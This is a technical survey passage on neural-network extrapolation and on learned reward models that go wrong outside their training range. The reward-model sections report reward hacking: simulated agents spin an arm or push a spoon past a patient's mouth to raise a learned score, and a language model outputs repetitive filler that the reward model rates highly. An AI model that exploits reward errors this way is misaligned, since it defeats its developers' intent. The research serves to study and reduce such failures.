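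Hanin's networks include a separate linear term that the penalty doesn't cover, and he leaves open whether gradient descent finds the fits with the smallest weights. In practice, though, trained networks seem to behave in a broadly similar way. Ziomek and colleagues fitted ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units to a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the networks typically continued the trend near its edge. Versions with layer normalization soon levelled off instead, which was wrong for the line and the parabola.

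### Linear targets and missing directions

When the target is linear, continuing in a straight line is correct as long as the slope is right in every direction. To learn those slopes, a ReLU network needs more varied data than linear regression does. If all the training examples have positive x, the functions 2x and 2·max(0, x) fit them equally well, but at x = −5 the first gives −10 and the second gives 0. Linear regression can represent only the first function, while a ReLU network can represent both, and a hidden unit that is off for every training example receives no training signal.

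Xu and colleagues give two conditions under which a network with one hidden layer in the NTK limit learns a linear target correctly everywhere:

- The training set contains a full set of perpendicular vectors and their negatives. With two inputs, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough, and in general a target with d inputs needs only 2d examples.
- The training distribution covers a connected region that includes a point in every direction from the origin. The network then converges to the correct function as the number of examples grows.

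A box around the origin meets the second condition, but the same box moved far to one side does not. The researchers checked the first condition by computing the infinite-width solution for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to within machine precision.

They then tested the idea on ordinary networks, using 10,000 training examples and linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. Training values went up to 5 or 10 in size, and test values went up to 20 or 50. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions. The networks often extrapolated badly when the first input was fixed at 0.1 in every training example, or when some inputs were restricted to only positive or only negative values.

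When the first input is fixed, the training data contain no information about its slope, so linear regression would fail too. When the inputs are all positive but otherwise varied, linear regression would find the right answer, so the network's extra flexibility causes the failure. All-positive data may be common, because quantities such as length, age and price are never negative. The failure does harm only if the network later receives values in the missing directions, for example after someone has shifted or rescaled the inputs.

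Xu and colleagues suggest that directions missing from the training data may also explain some failures caused by misleading correlations. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, for example, the collection lacks the combination of a camel and a green field. This is an analogy, since their theorem covers linear targets, not photographs.

More recent work has moved beyond the NTK, though only for a very small network. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study two hidden ReLU units whose input and output weights both change substantially during training. The target is a linear function a·x and the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, which covers every direction. They prove that gradient descent very probably finds the exact solution,

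max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x) = a·x,

and that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The equation holds for every x, so it follows that the network extrapolates correctly at any distance, although the paper is about training and does not test extrapolation.

The proof assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. In experiments with random signs, the two matched about half the time, and training then got stuck. Larger networks usually avoid this problem because their output weights rarely all start with the same sign.

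### ReLU, sigmoid and GELU on the same parabola

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues compared three activation functions by training networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to fit x² from −3 to 3. They then evaluated the networks from −6 to 6. With all three functions, the networks matched the curve almost exactly within the training range but diverged from it soon outside that range.

| Activation | A single unit far from zero | The network beyond the training range |
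|---|---|---|
| ReLU | grows on one side, zero on the other | straight lines, roughly 6x − 9 on the right |
| Sigmoid | constant on both sides | plateaus near 20 and 23 |
| GELU | grows on one side, approaches zero on the other | slopes approach +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left |

The ReLU formula is an illustration based on the parabola's slope of 6 at x = 3. It gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 1,191 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. More data within the training range would not remove this error, because the outermost piece of a ReLU network would still be a straight line. In a separate test, Rocha and colleagues gave fixed-width ReLU networks between 5 and 150 training points. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the kinks were better placed.

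A sigmoid unit's output approaches 0 or 1 as its input moves far from zero, so the network's output levels off at a constant. The plateaus were well above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the data, because many units' outputs were still changing at that edge. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth with one input approach a constant exponentially fast on each side. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the plateau may still begin far from the data.

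### Why a GELU network grows on both sides

A GELU unit takes an input x and outputs xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The output grows without bound only as x increases.

But a hidden unit receives wx + b, and if w is negative the unit grows towards the left. Adding two units with opposite input weights shows the effect:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x(Φ(x) − Φ(−x)) = x·erf(x/√2).

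The error function erf approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum approaches |x| and grows on both sides.

In a full network, let w be a unit's input weight and v its output weight. The slope far to the right is the sum of v·w over the units with positive w, and the slope far to the left is the sum over those with negative w. In the network fitted to x², the 34 units with positive input weights produced the right-hand slope of +5.50. The 30 with negative input weights produced the left-hand slope of −5.93, meaning that the output rises as x moves left. The outputs were about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200.

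Rocha and colleagues repeated the fit with 4 to 128 hidden units and three random starts for each width. Of the 15 networks, 14 grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so it flattened on the left.

If the logits of a GELU classifier with one hidden layer also approach fixed, unequal slopes, its confidence will tend to 1, as a ReLU classifier's does. This is an inference from regression networks, and it does not extend directly to whole transformers. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, because the outputs of large image and text networks often revert to a constant.

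### No activation is best for every curve

Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two. The ranking changes when the true curve levels off. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes networks trained on two years of soil consolidation, the slow compression of soil under a load, and tested on predictions up to ten years. All of them fitted the training period to within about 2 to 3 mm. Beyond it, the typical error was 104 mm with ReLU, whose predictions kept growing in a straight line, and 32 mm with tanh and sigmoid, whose predictions levelled off too early. Tanh and sigmoid had smaller errors because they better matched this particular curve, a difference that was not visible in the fit to the first two years.

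*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) had already reported this contrast between ReLU and tanh. In networks with 512 hidden units fitted between −5 and 5, the ReLU networks diverged outside that range and the tanh networks levelled off.

Xu and colleagues also tried matching the activation to the target function. Networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough. Networks that squared their inputs extrapolated quadratics well with two layers of weights but badly with four, because a four-layer network squares three times and can produce terms up to x⁸. Choosing an activation therefore requires guessing the target's shape beyond the training data, and even a network with a matching activation can extrapolate badly if it has too many layers.

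### The absolute value as a control

The failures on x² might have come from too little data or poor training rather than from the shape of the target. The function |x| helps separate these explanations. It equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so two ReLU units can represent it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner at x = 0 extrapolates |x| with essentially no error. Hanin's theorem gives the same result for fits with the smallest weights if there are at least two training points on each side of the corner, because the outermost two on each side then lie on the correct line.

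According to Rocha and colleagues, this kind of success requires a piecewise linear target whose corners all lie inside the training range. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, for example, but training on three of the teeth gives it no information about the other 47. Similarly, if the training data for |x| run only from 1 to 3, they miss the corner at 0. All the examples then lie on the line y = x, and the fit with the smallest weights predicts −3 at x = −3, where the true value is 3.

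Meeting both requirements does not guarantee correct extrapolation. Xu and colleagues show one network that extrapolated |x| correctly and another, trained with different settings, that did not, and they found the same for |x₁| + |x₂|. The control supports the view that the target's shape limits what a ReLU network can extrapolate, but training still affects whether the network extrapolates as well as that shape allows.

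Few real relationships are piecewise linear, but designers can sometimes calculate the curved part themselves and leave the network a linear task. Xu and colleagues did this for a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, in which a network had to predict each body's next velocity. When the network received only masses, positions and velocities, it extrapolated badly to new masses and distances. They then added an input for each pair of bodies, equal to the other body's mass times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. Choosing this input required already knowing the law of gravity. The network could in principle have calculated it from the original inputs, but supplying it made the remaining task close to linear, and the network extrapolated better.

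## Image and text networks that fall back to a constant answer

When an image network receives unfamiliar images whose pixel values stay in the normal range, its output often moves toward one fixed, cautious answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this pattern across eight datasets. Their results are the strongest evidence against assuming that networks usually become extreme on out-of-distribution inputs.

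### The optimal constant solution

The optimal constant solution is the answer that gives the lowest average training loss when a network must give the same answer to every input. It depends on the loss function.

| Training loss | Network's output | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | a probability for each class | each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | a number | the average training label |
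| Gaussian likelihood | a mean and a spread | the mean and spread of all the training labels |

Kang and colleagues proposed that a network's predictions approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. For a network trained with cross-entropy on ten equally common classes, that constant is a probability of 10% for each class.

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on photographs, faces and skin images, and a small transformer, DistilBERT, trained on Amazon reviews. The test sets included both artificial examples, such as blurred faces, and natural ones, such as sketches of objects that the network had been trained to recognize in photographs, or skin images from patients in another country.

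The researchers measured how far a test set had shifted by training a second, simple classifier to tell test images from training images. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to the correct label, "test", for the test images. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can.

For squared error, the distance between a prediction and the constant was the squared difference. For the other two losses, it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they match. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that puts 90% on one class and spreads the rest evenly is 1.76 from the constant. With 50% on one class and the rest spread evenly, the distance is 0.51.

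As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant with all three losses and both kinds of architecture. The Gaussian networks' predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that all outputs get smaller on such inputs.

The OOD score measures how easily a test set can be told apart from the training data, which is not quite the same as its distance from that data. If some training photographs were taken at night, a test set of only night photographs would get a high score even though the network had learned from similar ones. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't separate a distant input from a much more distant one. The text evidence is weaker than the image evidence because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone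 could have moved the average prediction toward the constant.

A network's output can also move toward the constant without reaching it. In the 2018 tests by Hein and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.800 on images of house numbers, where the constant would have given 0.10. Even confidence that high can help flag unfamiliar images if it is higher still on familiar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one between 75% and 99% of the time, depending on the datasets and architecture, compared with 50% for guessing.

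### Why the signal from an unfamiliar image shrinks

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by a weight matrix and adds constants, called biases. Training makes the matrix respond strongly to the few directions in which signals from training images mostly lie.

For example, a layer might double the first number in its input, ignore the second and add a bias of 1. It turns a familiar input of (3, 0.1) into 7, of which 6 comes from the input. An unfamiliar input of (0.5, 3) has about the same length but points in a direction that the layer mostly ignores. The layer turns it into 2, and half of that is the bias. After several such layers, the output for an unfamiliar input depends mostly on the biases.

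Kang and colleagues measured each step of this mechanism in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- **Alignment.** As they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, a smaller share of the signal lay in the directions to which the next weight matrix responds most.
- **Size.** The product of the weights and the signal shrank in the later layers, and it shrank more with each layer.
- **Biases.** When they set the signal entering one of the last layers to zero, the rest of the network produced something close to the optimal constant solution.

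A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions. Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already found that unfamiliar images produce weaker signals in a network's final layer. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) had also shown that the size of the final features alone is a good indicator that an image belongs to a class absent from the training data.

A plausible reason the biases add up to the best constant is that networks learn this constant first, before they learn to tell inputs apart. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves this order of learning for deep linear networks with biases and reports observing it in convolutional networks.

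Kang and colleagues also analysed an idealized ReLU network with two classes. In a deep and wide enough network, training pushes each weight matrix toward responding to a single direction, so a signal that misses this direction in any layer should almost vanish. The theorem supports this less firmly than its description suggests, because its upper limit on the output contains a term that does not approach zero as the network gets deeper, although an intermediate step in the proof has a tighter limit that does. A separate result shows that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. The bias matches the optimal constant only if the two classes occur in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set.

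### Predicting rewards of +1, −4 and 0

If the constant answer happens to be a cautious one, a network that falls back to it will become cautious without any separate estimate of uncertainty. To test this, Kang and colleagues used a task in which an agent sees an image and either names its class or abstains. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

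p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

so answering is worthwhile only when p is above 80%.

The researchers trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option, and the agent picked the option with the highest prediction. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so always naming the same class would be right a tenth of the time and earn 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average. The optimal constant solution, meaning the fixed predictions with the lowest squared error, is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved toward these values and the agent abstained more often.

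They then compared the reward predictor with two other agents on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. One was an ordinary classifier that always named its most probable class. The other, an "oracle", had access to the rewards and used the shifted test data to choose the best confidence threshold for abstaining. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The reward predictor's advantage over the classifier grew with the shift and was large compared with the oracle's advantage over the reward predictor.

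This shows that the choice of training loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar images. The comparison did not include a classifier with a simple 80% threshold, so it doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than using one. The authors expect that better methods exist.

The caution also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, naming any class would score 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 on average, slightly more than abstaining, so a network that fell back to its constant answer would guess.

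### Reward models that fall back to a high score

The networks in this test predicted rewards, so classifiers are not the only networks that fall back to a constant. But this is safe only if the constant is low enough, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a reward model can fall back to a high one.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, and called a question unfamiliar if the original model lacked the knowledge to answer it. On such questions, the fine-tuned model fell back to the best blind guess for its unfamiliar training examples, not for all its training examples. In one test, the training answers to familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached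 the same split between B and C.

Reward models behaved the same way. The researchers trained two of them to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct for both models, while the unfamiliar ones were all correct for one model and all wrong for the other. On new unfamiliar examples, the first model's predicted reward approached 1 and the second's approached 0.

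The researchers then trained language models to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's responses, which could contain true facts that Llama 2 could not verify. It greatly overestimated the rewards of unfamiliar responses. A "conservative" reward model learned from Llama 2's own responses, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so it learned to give low scores on those topics. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

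| Task | Fine-tuning on examples only | With the standard reward model | With the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plot summaries | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

These reward models learned from numerical scores. When a reward model is trained on comparisons instead, the loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it doesn't determine the constant. An unfamiliar response could therefore get a fallback score above or below the scores of ordinary responses. Even an average score would rank it above familiar responses that raters disliked.

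### Why scaled images behave differently

The reversion may seem to contradict the theorem that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled up, but both can hold for the same network. If β is positive, max(0, βz) = β·max(0, z), so scaling a ReLU unit's input scales its output equally. In a network whose only bias b is in the final layer, this gives

f(βx) = β·s(x) + b,

where s(x) is the part of the output that comes from the input. Suppose b is 0.1 and s(x) is 5 for a familiar image but only 0.2 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar image gives 0.3, close to the constant. Multiplied by 50, the same image gives 10.1. The mechanism makes s(x) small, but scaling can make up for that unless s(x) is exactly zero.

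Kang and colleagues did not scale their images in this way. Rotation and blur do not multiply an image's overall size, and noise can increase it only by a limited amount if the pixels stay valid. Their theory also limits inputs to a length of at most 1. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had already distinguished images scaled far beyond the valid range from unfamiliar images within it. However, keeping images within the valid range doesn't guarantee low confidence. Predictions on the scaled noise of Hein and colleagues almost always remained highly confident after the noise was projected into that range.

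Normalization layers may also explain the reversion, because they limit the size of the signals inside a network. Rocha and colleagues list them as one reason why large networks revert while small regression networks diverge, but they did not test this. Kang and colleagues trained networks with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither. All three showed similar trends under rotation and noise, so the reversion doesn't require normalization.

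Normalization may matter more when an input takes an extreme value. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on nine measurements of proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger proteins. Networks with and without layer normalization did almost equally well on small proteins, but on larger ones, those with it explained about 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for those without it. The networks without it also made more extreme predictions.

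Rocha and colleagues also point out that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because the networks with squared error and Gaussian losses reverted too, and softmax still allows a confidence of nearly 1. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of inputs matters. According to their theory, when there are very many inputs, the neural tangent kernel is nearly constant for those of modest size, and most of these could count as out-of-distribution. They did not test this explanation.

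### Adversarial inputs and the search for high scores

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. In one, they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to the inputs of a network that estimates age from faces. The network's internal signals grew and it predicted higher ages, whereas blurring the faces made it revert to the constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can thus contain an exaggerated version of a feature that the network responds to.

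The other case was adversarial images of digits, made by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. These images were more out-of-distribution than the originals by the OOD score, but their predictions were further from the constant and their internal signals were larger in every layer. The paper suggests that choosing the pixel changes to increase the loss had aligned the images more closely with the network's weights.

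A search can have this effect because it can follow the slope of the output to find directions that a layer responds to. If the layer responds to only a few directions, random changes rarely produce a strong signal in it. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, for example, a random direction typically has only about 1% of its length along any given direction, because 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

An agent trained on a learned reward also searches for inputs with high outputs. In the task with rewards of +1, −4 and 0, the agent could only choose among fixed options for a given image. A language model writes the response being scored, so it can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Even if 99 out of 100 unfamiliar responses fell back to an average score, training would favour the one that scored higher. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' test of adversarial digits on a classifier.

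*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examined reward-hacked responses, which earn high scores without being good, on 15 datasets with four language models. In the internal representation of the paper's own reward model, these responses consistently lay far from ordinary ones, so being unusual evidently did not prevent them from earning high scores.

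## Learned rewards at extreme values of familiar features

A reward network's score may rise with a robot's speed or an answer's length within the training range, and may keep rising far beyond it. Many image networks revert to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, but an agent trained on a learned reward searches for behavior that keeps raising the score. In the clearest experiment on this, from 2022, a simulated robot arm that should have reached for a target instead learned to spin at speeds absent from the reward's training data.

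### From classifiers to rewards

The argument about classifiers carries over to rewards in several steps, and the support for them varies.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Along any ray, a ReLU reward network eventually enters a last linear region. | Proved: the proof for classifiers does not depend on what the outputs mean. |
| If the terminal slope is not zero, the reward rises or falls without limit, and the implied preference over any fixed alternative tends to 1 or 0. | Proved, by algebra. |
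| Small networks become almost straight just beyond their training data. | Measured on fitted curves. |
| Small reward networks do the same. | Inferred from the curves. |
| Agents trained on a learned reward reach feature values outside its training range and score highly there. | Measured in simulated robots. |
| Reward models built on transformers extrapolate in the same way. | Inferred, and only loosely, because transformers are not piecewise linear. |

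The extrapolated reward can still be roughly right, since a rising straight line is a reasonable approximation if people prefer more of a feature at every level.

### A reward for speed

Suppose raters compare clips of a robot moving at speeds between 0 and 10, and training produces the reward

r(v) = 0.5·max(0, v) − 0.4·max(0, v − 6).

The reward rises by 0.5 per unit of speed up to 6 and by 0.1 per unit after that. This would be a sensible fit if raters liked faster movement but cared less about further increases above 6.

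| Speed v | Reward r(v) | Implied probability that a rater prefers v to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 12.4 | 0.9999 |

Raters are nearly indifferent between speeds of 9 and 10, and the learned reward gives a probability of 0.525 that they prefer 10. It also gives a probability of 0.9999 that they prefer 100 to 10, although no comparison involved a speed above 10. This can happen even if the reward fits perfectly within the training range, because it keeps rising at its final slope of 0.1 for another 90 units of speed. Raters might find a robot moving at 100 dangerous, but their comparisons could not have shown this.

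Even the sign of the terminal slope can depend on chance. If 100 raters compare 10 with 9, the share who choose 10 has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it could easily be 47.5% instead of 52.5%. A network fitted to 47.5% would have a slope of −0.1 near the edge. If that slope continued to 100, the network would predict a probability of only 0.0001 that raters prefer 100 to 10. Distinguishing 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons of 10 with 9. About 100 comparisons of 10 with 6 would be enough to determine the sign, but only if preference is linear in speed between 6 and 10.

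### Why optimization makes the errors worse

Above a speed of 6, the reward in this example equals 0.1v + 2.4, so moving faster always scores more. The agent stops speeding up only when the environment prevents it, for example through the motors' top speed, or when a penalty outweighs the gain. A penalty of 0.05 per unit of speed would be too small, since the total would still rise by 0.05 per unit, but a penalty of 0.2 per unit would make 6 the best speed.

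When there are many features, an agent also moves each one in the direction where the learned reward is too high. Suppose 20 features have no effect on the true reward, but the network has learned a slope of +0.1 or −0.1 for each. During training every feature stayed between −1 and 1, while the environment allows values from −50 to 50. If the features take random values in the wider range, their errors partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 13 in either direction. An agent that can set every feature will set each one to 50 or −50 to match the sign of its slope, and the errors add up to 100. A test on randomly chosen extreme inputs would greatly underestimate the error that the agent finds.

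The agent avoids directions in which the slope is too low, so those errors make it miss opportunities but do not lead it into bad situations. This asymmetry would exist even if the network's errors averaged zero.

### A robot arm that learned to spin

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested learned rewards on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. In the Reacher task, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque the arm uses. The researchers took an agent trained on the true reward and made it act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced runs of varying quality. They paired these runs and used the true reward, in place of human raters, to judge which run in each pair was better. They trained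 a network with two hidden layers of leaky ReLU units on up to 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a new agent on the learned reward.

The table compares this new agent with a reference agent trained on the true reward. The new agent's figure comes first in each pair, and each figure is an average over three runs. The other two tasks are feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch.

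| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the new agent got a higher learned reward but behaved far worse. Poor training of the agent can't explain this, because the agent did raise the learned reward.

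The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher rewards on average, so the network learned a slight upward slope for velocity. Spinning took the velocity far beyond its values in training, where even a slight slope produced a large reward, much as in the speed example. The network had also learned wrong slopes for the fingertip's position and one of the torques, so velocity may not account for the whole score. Removing the joint angles, joint velocities and other irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved the agent's performance.

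Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to misleading correlations and do not discuss linear regions. They measured the reward's slopes along the agent's own run, which shows that the reward still rose with velocity at those speeds. The claim that the network had entered its last linear region there is an inference. Leaky ReLU units make the reward less likely to become constant at extreme inputs, since they keep a small slope for negative inputs and a layer of them can't switch off completely.

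The feeding task resembles the earlier example of fitting |x| without training data on both sides of the corner. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction. Most of the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in one direction, with a nearly constant slope. A correct reward would have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. The agent moved the spoon to the mouth, then into and behind the patient's head.

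More comparisons of the same kind did not help in the Reacher task. The new agent's true reward was −13.3 with 780 comparisons and −11.9 with 7,140, but it fell to −42.7 with 52,326, even though the network's accuracy had risen. Three runs per setting are too few to show that more data made things worse.

A closer fit within the training range did not guarantee a better reward outside it either. Tien and colleagues compared two network sizes using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that can't affect the best behaviour. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 0.707 for uncorrelated ones. On the states used for reward training, the larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states the agent visited, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598), so its reward there was uncorrelated with the true one.

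The results were different for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was again higher for a worse agent than for the reference agent. With 7,140 it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326 it was correctly higher for the reference agent. The new agent still ran poorly, which the researchers attribute to the reinforcement learning and not to the reward. In this task a reward that keeps rising with speed is correct, so the result fits the earlier finding that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the target is linear.

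### Impossible movements and unfamiliar text

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards could be unreliable outside the training range even when agents trained on them performed well. In one environment, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They trained a network to predict the reward of each step, and agents trained on its output earned as much as agents trained on the exact function it imitated (12.0 in both cases).

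EPIC nevertheless gave this network a large distance from the true reward, 0.690. EPIC pairs states at random to compute the distance, so the balls appear to teleport from one moment to the next. One of the network's inputs was a squared distance between the two moments, which becomes extreme when a ball jumps across the scene. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the unreliable values to such features. When they included teleporting steps in the training data, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014. Their own measure, DARD, uses only steps that are physically possible or nearly so, and it gave the original network a distance of 0.028.

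These networks used tanh units, not ReLU, so their outputs level off, but they can still level off at the wrong value. The comparison also shows that wrong outputs outside the training range do no harm if the agent can't reach the states that produce them. An agent could make the Reacher arm spin but could not make a ball teleport.

Language models can produce almost any text, so they can more easily leave the range of the training data. In an extreme case from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a heavily optimized model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It wrote a long loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and transparency, and named no company. The reward model used to train it scored this response 7.1, while the "gold" reward, which stood in for the true one, was −0.9.

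Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why such errors can persist no matter how much data developers collect from the original language model. A reward model of limited flexibility can't match human preferences everywhere, so training fits it to the responses the original model tends to write. That fit is generally not the best one for the responses the language model writes after further training.

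Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the language model's current output. If the current model is twice as likely as the original to write each of the two responses in a comparison, that comparison counts four times as much. Retraining the reward model with these weights improved the final language model on a summarization task and a chatbot task without new labels. But this method can only reweight existing comparisons, and the speed example has none above 10.

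### Values outside a disc

A related problem is better studied in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Many of these agents estimate action values, where an action value is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. The experiments described next concern action values, not learned rewards, although ReLU networks often represent both.

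*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) illustrates the problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A ReLU network learned the function

y = c·√(x₁² + x₂²)

from points inside a disc of radius 0.5, and the researchers then plotted its predictions over the square from −1 to 1. The function rises steadily from the centre of the disc to its edge, and the network's predictions continued to rise outside. The paper calls this catastrophic overestimation.

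The formula itself also keeps rising outside the disc, so high predictions there would be correct if it still held. But the paper defines the values only inside the disc. Because the data provide no evidence about actions outside it, the paper takes the cautious view that their predicted values should stay below the highest value inside. The network overestimates by this standard, and an agent choosing the action with the highest predicted value would always choose one outside the disc.

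The researchers tried two changes, layer normalization and reward scaling:

- **Layer normalization** alone lowered the predictions outside the disc, but they remained higher than those inside.
- **Reward scaling** means multiplying all rewards by a constant c, which does not change which behaviour is best. Together with layer normalization, raising c from 1 to 100 made the outside predictions noticeably lower. Over a wider square, from −5 to 5, they stayed closer to zero.

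Scaling worked only when combined with layer normalization. The paper attributes its effect to larger outputs forcing the network to distinguish more finely between nearby inputs. A training step at a point on the disc's edge changed predictions outside the disc a lot with c = 1 but much less with c = 100, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. With c = 100, those predictions therefore stayed closer to their small initial values.

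The same paper shows how strongly maximization pushes actions toward the limits of what is possible. The researchers fitted action values to recordings of simulated robots, then trained a policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The table gives each action's size as a fraction of the largest the robot allows.

| Recordings | Average size in the data | Size when maximizing value | The same, with layer normalization |
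|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The agent almost always chose actions at the robot's physical limits, and layer normalization by itself made no real difference. We would expect this if the estimated values kept rising with action size and only the environment stopped the agent from going further. The size of these actions doesn't prove that they were all bad, since full power is sometimes the right choice.

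The researchers also trained the network to output the lowest possible value for actions at least 100 times beyond the robot's limits, which makes its values decrease outside the data. Placing these artificial examples close to the limits worked less well because they distorted the values of possible actions. Together with scaling and layer normalization, this method achieved an average score of 81.6 on eight maze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods.

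A similar trick might work for learned rewards. In the speed example, developers could add artificial comparisons in which a speed of 1,000 loses to a speed of 10. The paper did not test this on rewards, and developers would need to know in advance that the extreme value is bad.

Errors in a learned reward are harder to correct through interaction than errors in action values. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an agent that can still interact with its environment chooses overestimated actions more often and collects data on them, which corrects the estimate. This works only if the agent receives the true reward. An agent trained on a frozen reward model receives only the model's score, so trying the action again gives it the same wrong score.

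### Rewards that helped agents outperform their teachers

Sometimes the purpose of learning a reward is to extrapolate beyond the demonstrations. An agent that copies its demonstrations can hardly outperform them, but an agent trained on a reward that correctly extends the trend from poor to mediocre demonstrations may learn to perform well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method based on this idea. T-REX trains a reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss to reproduce a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best, then trains an agent on the learned reward.

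The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games tested, and more than doubled its score in four. The table shows those four games and the two with the most instructive problems.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
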